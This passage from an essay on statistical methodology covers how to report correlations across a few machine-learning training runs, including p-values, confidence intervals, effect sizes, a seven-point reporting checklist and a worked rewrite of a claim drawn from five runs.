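If no effect were real, 24 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive 71 per cent of the time, and 704 tests would give about 35 false positives on average. In the audit's text, 32 of 83 relevant papers reported how much their results varied, which leaves 51 that did not, but a table gives that number as 59. On either count, most of the relevant papers gave only an average or a similar single figure.

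These three audits show that researchers often leave out uncertainty and corrections when they compare methods. Correlation results are probably not reported much better, but none of the audits counts correlation tests separately, so we can't tell from them how often papers omit the number of independent runs behind a correlation. None of the audits covers papers published after 2023.

### The dispute over p-values

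Many statisticians think significance tests do more harm than good. A social-psychology journal banned them in 2015, and in 2019 an editorial in *The American Statistician* urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Computer scientists seem less troubled by them. Jessica Hullman (2022) writes in *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* that she was surprised by how many colleagues and students assume such tests are the standard way to analyse data.

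Krishnamachari takes a middle position and would keep the p-value but report it last, after the effect size, its confidence interval and the conditions in which the effect holds. Krishnamachari's reason is that a reader who sees only a p-value "has nothing they can act on".

Destefanis and colleagues go further and avoid significance tests in their own analysis. They compared the reproducibility of journal and conference papers using two methods of computing intervals, and the difference was significant under only one. They also report a Spearman correlation of 0.42 between a paper's length and its reproducibility, with a scatter plot but no p-value. They omit the interval that most critics of p-values would report instead. With 101 papers, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.57.

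Komaroff defends significance testing as a way to filter out chance correlations. With 30 observations of unrelated quantities, 61 per cent of the simulated correlations were at least 0.1 in size, and only 8 per cent of those were significant. The filter stops being useful in very large samples. With 2,000 observations, every correlation was below 0.1, but 5 per cent were still significant. Komaroff thinks it unwise to draw a firm conclusion from five observations, and recommends repeating significant results on new data instead of banning the test.

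This simulation is good evidence against interpreting coefficients on their own, but not against using intervals, because checking whether an interval includes zero is nearly the same as running the t test. With five runs, the t test is significant when r is beyond ±0.878, and the Fisher interval excludes zero when r is beyond ±0.882.

The two approaches still lead to different reports at n = 5. If the observed correlation is 0.5, a researcher who applies only the filter reports p = 0.39 and may drop the predictor. One who reports the interval shows that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.96, so the experiment has barely tested the predictor. The interval is also more informative when the result is significant.

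A permutation test gives a valid p-value without normally distributed data, whereas the Fisher interval depends on normality and the bootstrap fails at n = 5. A report on five runs should therefore include both an interval and an exact p-value. Neither prevents selection bias, because publishing only the intervals that exclude zero exaggerates correlations as much as publishing only the significant coefficients.

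Reporting effect sizes without p-values would be a mistake. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a study of synthetic training images for hand detection, compares methods over three matched seeds. It reports Cohen's d alongside each paired t test, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It treats a d of about 0.8 as large and one above 1.2 as very large.

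With three seeds, d is the t statistic divided by √3, so it adds no information to the test. It is also very noisy. If two methods are equally good, d is beyond ±0.8 in 30 per cent of experiments and beyond ±1.2 in 17 per cent. The paper sensibly advises that a large d with p > 0.05 could still be due to chance. It also explains how to interpret a significant result with d below 0.2, but this cannot occur with three seeds. Significance requires a d of about 2.5 with three seeds, and a d below 0.2 would need about 100 seeds to be significant.

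Non-significant results need equally careful wording. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and states that this can establish the absence of a large effect, "not the absence of an effect". Even that holds only for very large effects, because with three seeds per configuration, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of up to 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds.

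### What to report

A report of a correlation across training runs needs seven things:

1. **The independent unit and n.** Without them, a reader cannot tell five runs from five checkpoints. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) shows the care this takes. Some of its standard deviations describe three seed averages, while others describe 21 combinations of data set and seed. The paper warns readers that the second kind includes differences between data sets.

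2. **How the researcher chose the seeds, and every run left out.** Choosing favourable runs can produce a strong correlation from unrelated quantities. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, set its seed counts in a preregistered plan. One comparison had eight seeds, and the plan allowed an extension to eleven for greater precision. A reader can therefore see that the researchers did not simply add seeds until they liked the result.

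3. **A scatter plot of every run.** The plot makes it obvious when a correlation depends on a single failed run. With five or ten runs, there is also room for a table of the values.

4. **The coefficient and its interval.** The interval shows how weak or strong the true correlation could be. The researcher should name the coefficient, since Pearson, Spearman and Kendall values are not interchangeable, and give the method used for the interval.

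5. **The exact p-value and the test.** "p < 0.05" could mean 0.049 or 0.0001, and different tests on the same few runs can disagree. Naming the rule also lets readers check it. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* calls a difference significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three normally distributed results per configuration, that rule has a false-positive rate of 7 per cent.

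6. **The number of relationships examined.** This includes every predictor, layer, checkpoint, data set and coefficient the researcher tried. Readers cannot correct for a search if they do not know its size.

7. **Whether the analysis was fixed in advance.** A p-value has its usual meaning only if the data did not influence the choice of test. Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, draws a parallel between p-hacking in statistics, which means trying analyses until one is significant, and similar practices in machine learning. If there was a plan, the report should link to it and list any departures. If there was none, the researcher should call the result exploratory.

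All seven fit in a short paragraph and a small figure. Reporting them costs almost nothing compared with training another model, so a limited budget doesn't justify leaving them out, even when it justifies having few runs.

### Rewriting a claim from five runs

A paper based on the five invented runs might include the sentence "The predictor correlates with error (r = 0.92, p = 0.03)." The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence presents a pattern in five runs as a general fact.

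Suppose the runs were five seeds of one configuration, the researcher trained no others and examined no other predictor, but chose the tests after seeing the data. The claim could then read:

> In five runs of one configuration (seeds 1 to 5, all shown in the figure), test-set error tended to be higher when the predictor was higher. The Pearson correlation was 0.92, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 0.99 if the data are normally distributed. The two-sided p-value was 0.027 by the t test, 0.050 by a permutation test on the same coefficient and 0.083 by a permutation test on ranks. We examined no other predictor, but we chose these tests after seeing the data. The relationship needs testing on new seeds.

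This version gives all three p-values because the researcher had not chosen a test beforehand. If the researcher had planned to use the t test, its p-value of 0.027 would be the main result and the other two would be checks on it.

The new version also replaces "error" with "test-set error", because the models may have nearly the same error rate on new images. The five errors have a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points. If the test set had 10,000 images, luck on those images alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22 points.

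Other histories of the same five points would call for different claims:

| Where the five points came from | What the claim should say |
|---|---|
| The strongest of 20 predictors | It is a candidate for further testing. Twenty independent, useless predictors would produce a correlation this strong in 42 per cent of experiments. |
| Five checkpoints of one run | The two quantities rose together in one run. The p-value should go, because n is 1 for a claim about the training procedure. |
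| Five learning rates, one run each | The learning rate varied too and may explain the relationship. |
| Five runs selected from ten after seeing the results | The correlation over all ten runs is the result to report. The p-value from the selected five is not valid. |

An abstract may have room for only one sentence about the correlation. For the original five seeds, that sentence could be: "In a preliminary experiment with five runs, the predictor and test-set error were positively correlated (r = 0.92, 95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.99)."
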